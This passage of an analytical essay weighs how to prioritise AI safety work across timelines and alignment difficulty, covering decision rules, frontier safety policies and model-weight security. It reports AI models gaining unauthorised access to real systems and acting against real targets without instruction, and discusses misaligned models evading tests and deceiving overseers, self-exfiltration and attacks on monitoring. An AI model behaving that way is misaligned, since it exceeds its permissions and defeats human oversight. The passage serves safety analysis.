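Extra safety work matters most when the outcome is uncertain. If people would survive anyway, or have almost no chance, slightly more progress rarely changes the result. A common way to model this uses log-odds, the logarithm of P/(1 − P), where P is the probability of survival. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (athowes, 2021) explains that this scale stretches out probabilities near zero and one. Going from 1% to 2% covers about the same distance as going from 50% to 67%.

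Suppose that each unit of effort adds the same small amount to the log-odds. A graph of survival against effort is then an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. If x stands for the log-odds, the curve and its slope are

P = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

dP/dx = P(1 − P)

The slope, which is the marginal gain from effort, is 0.25 at a 50% chance of survival, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 1%. Work that adds 0.1 to the log-odds would raise the chance of survival from 50% to 52.5%, from 90% to 90.9%, or from 1% to 1.1%.

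Kokotajlo used similar reasoning in the 2020 discussion. He supposed people had a 10% chance of success if there were "warning shots", meaning AI accidents serious enough to alarm people while there was still time to act, and a 1% chance otherwise. He thought he would probably do more good by focusing on scenarios with warning shots. This is consistent with the curve, on which the same amount of progress is about nine times as valuable in those scenarios.

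On this model, the best scenarios to target depend on how likely doom is. An optimist might put survival at 90% overall, with a 98% chance in four fifths of scenarios and 58% in the rest. General safety work that adds equally to the log-odds of survival everywhere then gets about three quarters of its value from the more dangerous fifth. Specialised work that helps only in that fifth is better if it adds more than 1.3 times as much there. If general work instead added equally to the probability of survival everywhere, specialised work would have to add more than five times as much. A pessimist who expects 1% survival in four fifths of scenarios and 46% in the rest should focus on the more hopeful fifth, where specialised work is better if it adds 1.2 times as much to the log-odds as general work.

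These thresholds are low enough to justify many bets, but they depend on the shape of the curve. Suppose safety work succeeds once progress reaches some unknown level. One more unit of progress then changes the outcome only if that level lies just beyond what people would have reached without it. If the required level has a bell-shaped distribution, the curve is S-shaped and a unit of progress is worth most near even odds. If the required level is equally likely to lie anywhere within a range, a unit of progress is worth as much at a 1% chance of survival as at 50%.

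The formula also leaves out how much work progress takes. A gain of 0.1 in log-odds might take one researcher a month if alignment is easy and a team ten years if it is hard. The formula doesn't account for other people who may be about to make the same discovery. It also ignores the possibility that a breakthrough achieves nothing until the last piece is in place, in which case a large effort could be worthwhile even though a small one would be useless.

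### Playing to your outs

Pessimists call concentrating on the hopeful scenarios "playing to your outs". In a card game, an out is a card that could still win the game for a losing player. Jeffrey Ladish applies the idea to AI risk in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. A player who is far behind and only tries to limit the damage will almost always lose. Such a player does better to work out which cards could still bring a win and play as if one of them were coming.

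Ladish was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought humanity was very likely doomed and proposed that people maximise the log-odds of survival, under the slogan "dying with dignity". Ladish thought his own strategy was the same and only the mindset differed. Delaney concludes that someone who thinks doom is very likely might expect most worlds where people survive to have long timelines, and so invest in those worlds.

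The analogy is weakest in that a card player can count the outs, but nobody has a list of the ways AI development could still go well. Ladish accepts this and says that playing to one's outs may mean spending most of the time looking for them. Readers who replied were more worried, fearing that people would mistake the outs they had thought of for all the outs there were, and damage the others through drastic plans.

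Another reason for caution is that the odds of separate assumptions multiply. A plan that relies on three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-three chance of being true, has only a 1-in-27 chance of working. To be the better choice, it must do more than 27 times as much good as a robust project when all three assumptions hold. People who respond to each obstacle by saying "we're doomed unless this is true" can easily make several such assumptions without multiplying the odds.

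Ladish distinguishes such comfortable but improbable assumptions from things that have to go right for people to survive at all. If every plausible route to safety requires secure data centres, working on security is reasonable even for someone who expects the other requirements to fail. It would hardly be a narrow bet, because the work contributes to many plans. Concentrating on ever fewer hopeful futures may also be hard on people, and *Not the end of all value* describes it as stifling.

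### Middling difficulty or the hard case

Similar reasoning applies to alignment difficulty. *Different senses of alignment by default*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out five views. The most optimistic is that any sufficiently intelligent system will behave well. The second is that companies' commercial incentives are enough to prevent disaster. The third is that preventing disaster also takes ordinary caution among staff and ordinary regulation. The fourth is that alignment takes special effort but is tractable, and the fifth is that it is so hard that only drastic restrictions on AI development would help.

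The post's author believes that effort matters most on the fourth view, which they consider a little under 50% likely. In the easier worlds, extra effort is mostly unnecessary. In the hardest, people would have to halt AI development through international coordination, which is extremely difficult. Research and policy could make the difference in the worlds between these, which the author calls the most "affectable".

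This is partly true by definition, because the fourth world is the one where special effort is both needed and sufficient. Nobody knows in advance whether a particular project belongs to that world, and a funder who judges the difficulty correctly gains nothing from it if they back the wrong technique. Still, the argument shows a limitation of the four test scenarios, which omit the middle of Martin's scale, where leverage may be greatest.

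Other people advise planning for the hard case, as cryptographers do when they assume that somebody intercepts every message. A code that is secure under that assumption is also secure when nobody is listening. Likewise, an alignment method that works on a system trying to deceive its overseers should also work on a more cooperative one. A capable misaligned AI might also search its overseers' defences for a single flaw it can exploit, so the average flaw is a poor guide to the danger.

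The cryptographer's argument works for methods that people can finish in time and afford. A theory that needs fifteen years to develop is no help in an easy world with a two-year timeline, and a safe design that costs ten times as much may lose to a careless competitor. *Different senses of alignment by default* also raises the concern that policies designed for the hardest world may do harm if alignment is tractable. It makes sense to choose which methods to develop by where effort could change the outcome, and to test those methods against hard cases. *Saturating the difficulty levels of alignment* also favours having different people work on different levels of difficulty.

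### Bumpers as a bet on middling difficulty

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) sets out a strategy that depends on timelines being short and alignment being moderately difficult. Developers would train a model in roughly the usual way and inspect it for misalignment with many largely independent methods. If any method found warning signs, they would look for a rough cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again. They would release the model once the warning signs were gone and keep monitoring it.

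The proposal concerns early systems at about the level of human experts. It assumes that ordinary training might produce a misaligned system but can produce an aligned one, and that known techniques can distinguish the two before a misaligned system does irreversible harm. It also assumes that alignment theory will not mature in time to predict which training attempts will succeed. If the theory had another twenty years to develop, there would be less reason to rely on trial and error.

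A simple example shows why the approach suits moderately difficult alignment. Suppose the tests miss 5% of misaligned models and never flag an aligned one, and developers keep training new models until one passes.

| Chance that an attempt produces a misaligned model | Chance that the model which passes is misaligned | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 1 |
| 50% | 4.8% | 1.9 |
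| 99% | 83% | 17 |

The tests cut the risk by less than 1 percentage point in the first row, 45 points in the second and 16 in the third. They divide the odds of misalignment by 20 in every row, so they always add the same amount to the log-odds of alignment, which is the assumption behind the S-shaped curve. But the tests would probably perform worse in the hard case, where systems may learn to evade them. If they missed half of all misaligned models there, the model that passed would have a 98% chance of being misaligned.

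Repeated attempts can also weaken the tests, because each retraining selects a little for models that avoid detection. Anthropic thinks it plausible that developers with a full set of excellent tests could repeat the process thousands of times without much damage, but that with only two or three tests, even a handful of attempts could fail. It expects its main assumptions to start failing once systems become substantially better than humans at reasoning. It hopes that by then trustworthy expert-level AIs will be doing much of the safety research. Its evidence that tests can catch misalignment comes from models available in early 2025, which were far less capable than today's.

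The bet has some value outside its target scenario. If alignment is harder, repeated failures could provide the evidence needed to persuade a developer to change course. But if each attempt takes weeks, developers may not have time for 17 attempts on a short timeline, and a competitor may release something else first.

### Are the ratios large enough to justify a bet?

A high-leverage scenario raises the value of everything that helps in it, including robust work. Suppose that a scenario has probability p, and that any given piece of safety work does k times as much good there as elsewhere. A bet that helps only in that scenario beats robust work if, within the scenario, it does more than this many times as much good:

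1 + (1 − p)/(pk)

| Leverage of the scenario compared with others (k) | Bet's required advantage if p = 0.2 | Bet's required advantage if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The growth figures suggest a k of 2.1 to 6 for short timelines. Dividing that by Forethought's 1.29 to 1.54 gives roughly 1.4 to 4.6. The multiplier of three in *Timelines to what* falls within that range but is too uncertain to confirm it. k could be below 1 for a donor whose money would grow and have better uses by 2035. The S-shaped curve can produce much larger values, but only for someone who already knows the chance of survival in each scenario and trusts its shape.

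None of these arguments shows how much more good the bet does than robust work within the scenario. That depends on the project and who carries it out. A researcher inside a leading company who could install a nearly finished safeguard in 2027 might do several times as much good in that scenario as someone building general capacity. A newcomer without access might do less good than the person building general capacity. For the researcher, even a k of 1 could be enough to justify the bet if the scenario is reasonably likely.

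The forecast matters more here than the leverage arguments. If alignment is hard in half of all short-timeline worlds, Lifland and colleagues' 35 to 65% chance of arrival before 2028 implies an 18 to 33% chance of a short, hard scenario. With k at 1, a bet on that scenario needs an advantage of about 3 to 6. Ord's 10% chance of arrival before about 2029 implies a 5% chance of the scenario, which raises the required advantage to 20. A k of 3 would lower that to about 7, which is still a large advantage to expect from a project whose effects nobody can measure.

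## What can be decided when people disagree about the odds?

The funder in the worked example knew that the short, hard scenario had a probability of 0.2, but a real funder hears very different figures. Ord's forecast implies about 5%, which makes the bet worth 0.8 points, compared with 3 for the robust option. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues implies 18 to 33%, which makes the bet worth 2.9 to 5.3 points.

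Averaging the forecasts turns a disagreement about the odds into one about how much weight each forecast should get. If a funder gives equal weight to 5% and 25%, the average is 15% and the robust option is the better choice. If the higher figure gets three quarters of the weight, the average is 20% and the bet is better. The payoffs are also deeply uncertain, since the bet's 16 points are as doubtful as the 5% forecast.

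The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity did, think such probabilities are worth very little. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker, and that AI catastrophe has neither. It calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, unlike nuclear war, because further research could show that the true risk is zero.

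The AI Futures Project replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the odds of nuclear war are similarly uncertain. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 are below 16% and another quarter are above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The AI Futures Project admits that AI is the harder case but considers the difference one of degree. It worries most that people who can't calculate a risk will act as if it were zero, as many did with COVID-19 in early 2020.

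Rough odds are probably good enough to rule out extreme positions, such as ignoring short timelines altogether. They can't settle a choice that depends on whether a probability is above or below 19%.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord compares governments to a town near a volcano. Some experts expect an eruption within a year, and others expect one in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the first group is right, and earthworks to divert the lava in case the second is. This is good advice if the town can afford both, but a funder who can pay for only one project still has to choose which case to prepare for.

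### Two rules that need no probabilities

Decision theorists have rules for choosing without odds. Under maximin, the funder takes the option whose worst payoff is highest. Under minimax regret, the funder takes the option whose largest regret is smallest. The payoffs below come from the worked example.

| | Short, easy | Short, hard | Long, easy | Long, hard | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
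| Robust option | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Bet | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

People associate both maximin and minimax regret with robustness, but the two rules give opposite answers here. Under maximin, the funder chooses the robust option because its worst outcome is 3 points, compared with 0 for the bet. Under minimax regret, the funder chooses the bet because it risks missing out on at most 3 points, compared with 13 for the robust option.

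Maximin ignores how much the bet could achieve, so the funder would have to choose the robust option even if the bet achieved 16,000 points in the short, hard scenario. The rule also gives a different answer if "worst" refers to the state of the world rather than to the points gained. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 60% in the short, hard scenario and at most 30% in the others. If a point is a one-in-a-million cut in that risk, the short, hard scenario remains the worst whatever the funder does, and maximin favours the bet because it improves that scenario more than the robust option does.

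Regret doesn't change in this way, because the initial risk in a scenario is the same for both options and cancels out. But with only two options, minimax regret picks the one with the larger maximum advantage over the other, which amounts to assuming that the scenarios where those advantages occur are equally likely. The funder would therefore choose the bet even if everyone agreed that the short, hard scenario had a 1% chance. The bet's expected value would then be 0.16 points, against 3 for the robust option.

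Minimax regret can also make the choice between two projects depend on a third that the funder would reject. Suppose the third project scores 18 points in the long, easy scenario, −5 in the short, hard one and 0 in the others. The largest regrets are now 15 for the robust option, 18 for the bet and 21 for the third project. The funder rejects the third project but must switch from the bet to the robust option, although their scores haven't changed.

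Both rules also depend on which scenarios are listed. One extreme scenario can determine the result, so someone still has to judge which futures are too improbable to include, even if they don't assign numerical probabilities.

### Should anyone try to minimise regret?

Ord thinks that fear of regret already influences people's choices too much. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists choosing the plan with the least regret as one of 14 common mistakes. Ord's example is the five-year book project. If transformative AI arrived three and a half years in, while the publisher was typesetting the manuscript, he would feel terrible. But on his forecast, the chance of being overtaken reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth, and he says that no textbook on rationality tells people to base decisions on whether they might feel like "a chump".

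Minimax regret, the textbook rule of choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret, differs from the habit Ord describes. Suppose a quick project is worth 1 point whenever AI arrives, and a book is worth 10 if there is time to finish it and nothing otherwise. Choosing the book loses 1 point if AI comes early, while choosing the quick project loses 9 if it comes late. Minimax regret therefore favours the book. People who abandon the book for fear of being overtaken are ignoring the larger regret they would have if AI came late and they hadn't written it.

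Minimax regret and expected value disagree over a fairly narrow range. With Ord's 20% chance of being overtaken, expected value favors the book if it is worth more than 1.25 times as much as the quick project, while minimax regret requires it to be worth more than twice as much. Ord thinks that long projects with ten times the impact of the short-term alternatives are not that uncommon, and at that ratio both methods favor the long project.

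The best reply to Ord is that his argument depends on the 20% figure. Ryan Greenblatt, who replied to *Broad Timelines*, gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years. If automation by then made the book useless, the book would have to be worth twice as much as the quick project to match its expected value, which is also the minimax-regret threshold. A board whose members hold both views can't calculate one expected value that they all accept. They could agree to limit the largest regret, since this limits how badly the decision can turn out, whichever member's forecast proves right.

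That is a reasonable defence of the rule for groups, but an individual with a forecast they trust would be ignoring what they know about the odds if they followed the rule. Greenblatt's main objection to Ord was that work aimed at short timelines has more leverage. Ord accepts this but thinks it applies more to a technical researcher than to someone who could reach a senior government post by 2035.

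### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Maximin and minimax regret rank the options the funder already has. Robust Decision Making, which RAND researchers developed, is also a way to improve them. Planners test several candidate plans against hundreds of possible futures and look for the conditions under which each plan fails. They can do this before agreeing on how likely those conditions are.

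The first step is to frame the decision by listing the options, the goal and the uncertainties, and building a model that calculates results from them. For example, suppose the robust option takes two years and yields 3 points unless transformative AI arrives first. The bet takes one year and yields 16 points if it is ready in time, AI arrives within three years, and alignment difficulty is at level 7 or above on Martin's scale. Either project may overrun by up to three years, and a project fails if it yields nothing.

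The funder then tests both projects in 600 futures, which combine 15 arrival dates (1 to 15 years away), ten levels of difficulty and four lengths of overrun (0, 1, 2 or 3 years). The robust option fails in 100 of these futures and the bet fails in 576. These counts are not probabilities, because they depend on which futures the funder includes. If the funder considered arrival dates up to 30 years away, the robust option would fail in a smaller share of futures, without any new evidence about AI.

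Planners next look for what the failures have in common. All 100 failures of the robust option occur when AI arrives within four years, regardless of alignment difficulty. The bet fails whenever alignment is easier than level 7, AI takes more than three years to arrive, or the project overruns by three years. In a large model, planners use software to search for such patterns.

In the 48 futures where alignment is hard and AI arrives within three years, the bet succeeds in 24 and the robust option in 12. In the other 552, the bet achieves nothing. The funder can then ask how likely those 48 futures would have to be for the bet to be the better choice. People who disagree about the exact odds may still agree on whether they exceed that threshold.

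Finally, the funder revises the plans and tests them again. If the robust team can release a basic version after one year, worth 1 point and subject to the same overruns, the number of futures in which the team achieves nothing falls from 100 to 60. The funder might also decide in advance to move the team to other work if AI progress speeds up.

The method depends heavily on its model. If the model assumes that a project can't do harm, testing the project in more futures won't reveal that harm. Planners can use several models with different assumptions, but somebody still has to think of those assumptions.

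### An application to frontier safety policies

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) uses Robust Decision Making to criticise the policies in which leading AI companies state which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they will respond if they find them. These policies contain clear internal triggers, such as a capability level at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or withhold the model. They contain much less guidance on how companies, governments and the operators of power grids or hospitals should coordinate if prevention fails.

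Mengesha gives examples that don't fit the companies' separate categories of risk. A cyberattack might disable safety systems in a biology laboratory. A model might copy itself out of a company's control but fail to improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is. Without a shared plan, the people responsible would first discuss such a case during the emergency.

The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and update the scenarios after exercises and real incidents. Organisations might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed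 to act when the conditions in their own plan were met.

Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation to support the case for sharing plans. Players could avert a catastrophe if their combined contributions reached a threshold, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know what the threshold was. This evidence fits the proposal imperfectly, because companies would learn from a registry how others intend to respond, but not at what point AI becomes catastrophic.

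The registry would probably be most useful if the first serious accident is survivable and there is time to learn from it. If timelines are short and alignment is hard, there may be no such accident. Because time may be short, Mengesha proposes starting small, with a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review their plans and regular exercises. Mengesha also acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans they couldn't carry out.

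Mengesha applies the method's outlook more than the method itself, and doesn't build a model, compare the registry with other policies or test any of them against a set of possible futures. It is unclear whether anyone has done this for AI safety interventions. Mengesha cites a 2025 study that applied Robust Decision Making to British state support for nuclear power, where planners can at least model construction costs and electricity prices. There is no accepted model of how much a year of interpretability research reduces the risk of catastrophe. A full application to AI safety would therefore have to compare several rival models, and might mainly show which of their assumptions matter most.

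### When nobody knows whether an action helps

People can agree about the scenario and still disagree about whether a project does good or harm. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) but recognises that it could backfire. According to Wiblin, it might provoke a backlash, or leave many developers just below the limit with growing stocks of computer chips, ready to race as soon as it ended. But a long moratorium might become easier to maintain if it came to seem normal and discouraged investment in the technology.

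Suppose that a project yields 3 points if it works as intended and loses 3 if it backfires, and that the chance of backfiring is q. Its expected value is

3(1 − q) − 3q = 3 − 6q

If people can say only that q lies between 0.3 and 0.6, the project's expected value ranges from 1.2 to −0.6, so they can't tell whether it is better than doing nothing. Under maximin, they should do nothing, because the worst outcome is then 0 rather than −3. Under minimax regret, the two options tie, because each has a maximum regret of 3 points.

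Philosophers call the general problem cluelessness. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes a mild form from a serious one. In a mild case, leaving home a minute later may change whom a person meets and even who is born generations later, but the person has no particular reason to expect these changes to be good or bad and can reasonably ignore them. The moratorium is a more serious case because there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and people have no agreed way to weigh them.

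Someone who cares equally about everyone, however distant in time, has to consider many outcomes that nobody has thought of and others that people can describe only vaguely. In *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that an honest estimate of the difference in value between two actions should then be a range, which may well include both positive and negative values. If it does, such a person would have no grounds for calling a safety project better or worse than the alternative.

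If this is right, it undermines the case for robust work as well as for bets. A robust intervention is supposed to do no serious harm in any plausible scenario, and nobody can check that for effects they haven't imagined. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem, because inaction has unforeseen effects too.

DiGiovanni's argument is strongest for people who count every consequence into the distant future. Many funders aim more narrowly to make a catastrophe less likely over the next few decades, and they have some evidence about what would help. For example, they can ask whether a similar law drove companies abroad or a published method made models more dangerous. They would still have real doubts about the moratorium, but fewer about an audit that finds a flaw before a model's release. Funders who take his argument seriously but still have to act have some reason to prefer projects whose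 bad effects would show up early enough to stop them, though this doesn't answer his concern about the very long run.

### What opponents both endorse

If people with opposite views of AI both expect a measure to help, their agreement is some evidence that it does more good than harm. RAND's list of robust investments came from one group of analysts imagining different futures. Agreement between opponents is a harder test than this, because each side has reasons to look for flaws that the other would miss.

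In November 2025, three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen) published a joint article with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini had brought them together after a workshop where participants tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the near future. They disagreed widely about the longer term. The three forecasters' medians for "strong AGI", AI that can at least match people at virtually everything they can do, were between 2030 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

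The five authors nevertheless agreed on a fairly long list of policies. They thought AI companies should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should examine models during and after training. They also wanted better legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and governments with enough technical expertise to follow the industry and evaluate models, especially where national security is concerned. They supported research on alignment, including interpretability and better methods of supervision, and thought it generally good for AI products to spread through the economy.

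On several points they gave different reasons for the same conclusion.

| Shared conclusion | Authors of *AI 2027* | Authors of *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Fund alignment research, but don't rely on alignment alone | Alignment is essential for strong AGI, because other controls will fail as AIs become superhuman | Alignment is helpful, and other controls will help to manage the effects of AI |
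| Don't let current AIs control critical systems | People might hand over important decisions later, after rigorous evidence of safety | Controlling AI systems will remain a job for people |
| Don't let rapid AI self-improvement happen in secret | It could cause an explosive rise in capabilities | Other bottlenecks will probably prevent that, but openness is useful anyway |

In the 1990s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement, to explain how judges who disagree about the purpose of law can still agree on a verdict. Likewise, people can support protecting an endangered species because they think God made it, because they enjoy seeing it or because it might yield a medicine. In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed the same approach for AI policy, where people worried about present harms and people worried about future catastrophe often disagreed.

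In the joint article, all five authors thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, Lifland and colleagues had moved much of their probability to before 2028. None of the shared policies depended on the earlier forecast, so they have passed a small test of robustness. But they did not include the pause that Lifland and colleagues now call for.

### Does agreement favour weak measures?

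When each side can veto a proposal, only proposals that both sides expect to do some good survive, even if that good is small. Suppose one camp thinks a pause would do 10 points of good and the other thinks it would do 1 point of harm, while both think a reporting rule would do 1 point of good. Only the reporting rule would survive. Agreement between opponents is therefore better evidence that a measure helps than of how much it helps.

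Vague wording can also make people appear to agree. Everyone in the joint Asterisk article wants independent audits, but the article doesn't specify whether an auditor could stop a release or what would happen to a company that refused an audit. The two camps might disagree once somebody drafted a law. Some of the shared conclusions are much more definite. For example, keeping AIs from running technology companies would restrict the plans of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both aim to automate their own research.

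People disagree more sharply about whether the shared measures would be enough. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They propose measures such as early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They prefer these to restricting who can build powerful AI, because they think restrictions would concentrate power and make society more fragile. They expect defences to work best at the point of attack. Against phishing, for instance, they would rely on email filters and secure browsers, because a model that refuses to write suspicious emails would also refuse many legitimate ones.

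The AI Futures Project accepts that such controls are valuable early on, while AI is close to human ability, because they give people time to find something better. In one version of the story in *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. But ordinary security assumes that the attacker has limited resources and that the defender knows which systems to trust. An intelligence agency can't assume either, so it also has to make sure its own staff aren't working for the enemy. The AI Futures Project thinks superhuman AI would put everyone in the agency's position, and that defences without alignment would then fail.

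If alignment is easy, resilience may deal with most of what goes wrong, and a long timeline gives people more time to build it. If alignment is hard, resilience can delay a catastrophe or warn of one, but it probably can't hold back a capable, hostile system indefinitely. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that such systems are unlikely to appear soon, but that depends on timelines and alignment difficulty, on which the two sides never agreed. A funder can pay for the measures both sides support without settling that dispute, but the agreement doesn't show that those measures deserve the whole budget.

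The list also leaves out some of the work that people call robust. It includes evaluation, interpretability and governance, but the joint article doesn't mention protecting model weights from theft, and its only call for more trained people is for expertise in government. Neither side objects to security or to training researchers, so their absence isn't evidence against them, but the case for each needs support other than this agreement.

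## Does information security pay off in every scenario?

People with very different views of AI have reason to worry about the theft of model weights, because a stolen copy puts at risk whatever a careful developer plans to do with a powerful AI. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, argues that every good future relies on strong security. The policy researcher Tantum Collins suggests in the same article that security may be the rare issue on which everyone agrees.

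Attackers may target a company's model weights, its training methods or the computer systems on which it builds and runs its models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why the weights are so valuable to attackers. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

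The weights are also easier to guard than most secrets, because they take up terabytes and few people need to copy them. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights. If a model's weights took up 2 terabytes and the limit were 1 megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to send them out, and the defenders might notice in that time.

Training methods are harder to protect, because an employee can give one away in a conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stealing the best ideas could save a rival years of work.

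Some attackers would rather change a model than steal it. Someone with access to a company's systems could sabotage its safety research or train a model to secretly serve them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) lists sabotage and manipulation of the company's models, alongside theft, as threats its security has to prevent.

### Five levels of security

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people at AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

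| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or moderate efforts | Industry best practice everywhere, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access to the weights, interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of defence |
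| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Networks with no outside connection, protection like that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. They disagreed about the basics of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state determined to get in. The descriptions of SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses about what would work. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

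### What companies claim and what outsiders can check

AI companies commonly promise to protect their model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such promises in 11 of the company policies it compared, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice commit to adequate cybersecurity, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). How much protection the companies provide is much less clear.

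Anthropic has published more about its security than most developers. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which summarises the company's 186-page report, explains that its current security standard covers criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use novel attacks. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, including itself, can stop those attackers. It names ten of its security controls but has redacted caveats about six of them, without revealing which six.

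Outside estimates roughly agree with this. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on models that companies use internally, puts the leading companies at about SL3. Lisa Thiergart, in her talk *Security*, guesses that most are finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, and that a few may have started on SL4. She says no company states its level publicly.

Outsiders can't settle disputes about whether a company meets even the lower security levels. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company has promised to withstand corporate spies, which would include spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Someone at Anthropic replied that the company meets the standard, even against staff at partner companies who have physical access to the machines. Anthropic has to hide most of the evidence that would show who is right, because it would also help attackers.

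Independent checks have covered only parts of the problem. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Neither tested whether a spy could steal the weights. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack independent audits.

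### How the threat is growing

AI is making attackers more capable. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes cyber operations in which suspected state-sponsored groups and criminals used its Claude models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, down from every eight months. The essay adds that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours.

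Several incidents in the summer of 2026 involved the developers' own models. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes this to an error in an outside contractor's test environment that left the models connected to the internet.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a similar problem days later. It had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in late July and deliberately given the models internet access. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets without being instructed to. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a model tried to compromise an open-source software project.

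The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these results don't reliably show how often a released model would do such things. But a thief would also have the model without safeguards, and would presumably give it targets on purpose. The incidents show that test environments need the same protection as the rest of a company, since a model at its most dangerous may be running there.

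Some of the year's lapses were much more ordinary and didn't require the resources of a state. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic gained access to models they weren't authorized to use, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never reached the weights. A month earlier, a wrong setting in Anthropic's publishing system had revealed that Mythos Preview existed.

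Anthropic also expects stealing the weights to become relatively more attractive as it checks its customers more carefully and makes it harder to train rival models on Claude's output.

### What theft would change in each scenario

If timelines are short and alignment is easy, a stolen model obeys the thief. The developer may have spent months teaching it to refuse to help with biological weapons, but the thief can remove those refusals. Misuse is the main danger in this scenario, and security addresses it directly. SL3 already aims to stop well-resourced terrorists, so a company at that level would need further work mostly to stop states.

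If timelines are short and alignment is hard, security mainly protects a careful developer's lead. In *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, Karnofsky worries that a reckless group could steal an AI and rush to deploy it while its makers were still trying to make it safe. Suppose a careful company is six months ahead and theft would wipe out that lead. If better security cuts the chance of theft from 60% to 40%, the expected lead rises from 2.4 months to 3.6. The extra 1.2 months help only if the company spends them on safety and the problem can be solved in the time available.

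On a long timeline, rivals can catch up without stealing anything. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a company with a quarter of the leader's computing power could match the leader's present model after about 16 months. Theft also matters less if the leading companies publish their weights. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the weights of most known frontier models from China are already public. If alignment is easy, security on a long timeline therefore provides a series of delays, and each delay gives governments and other defenders time to prepare for what the next model can do.

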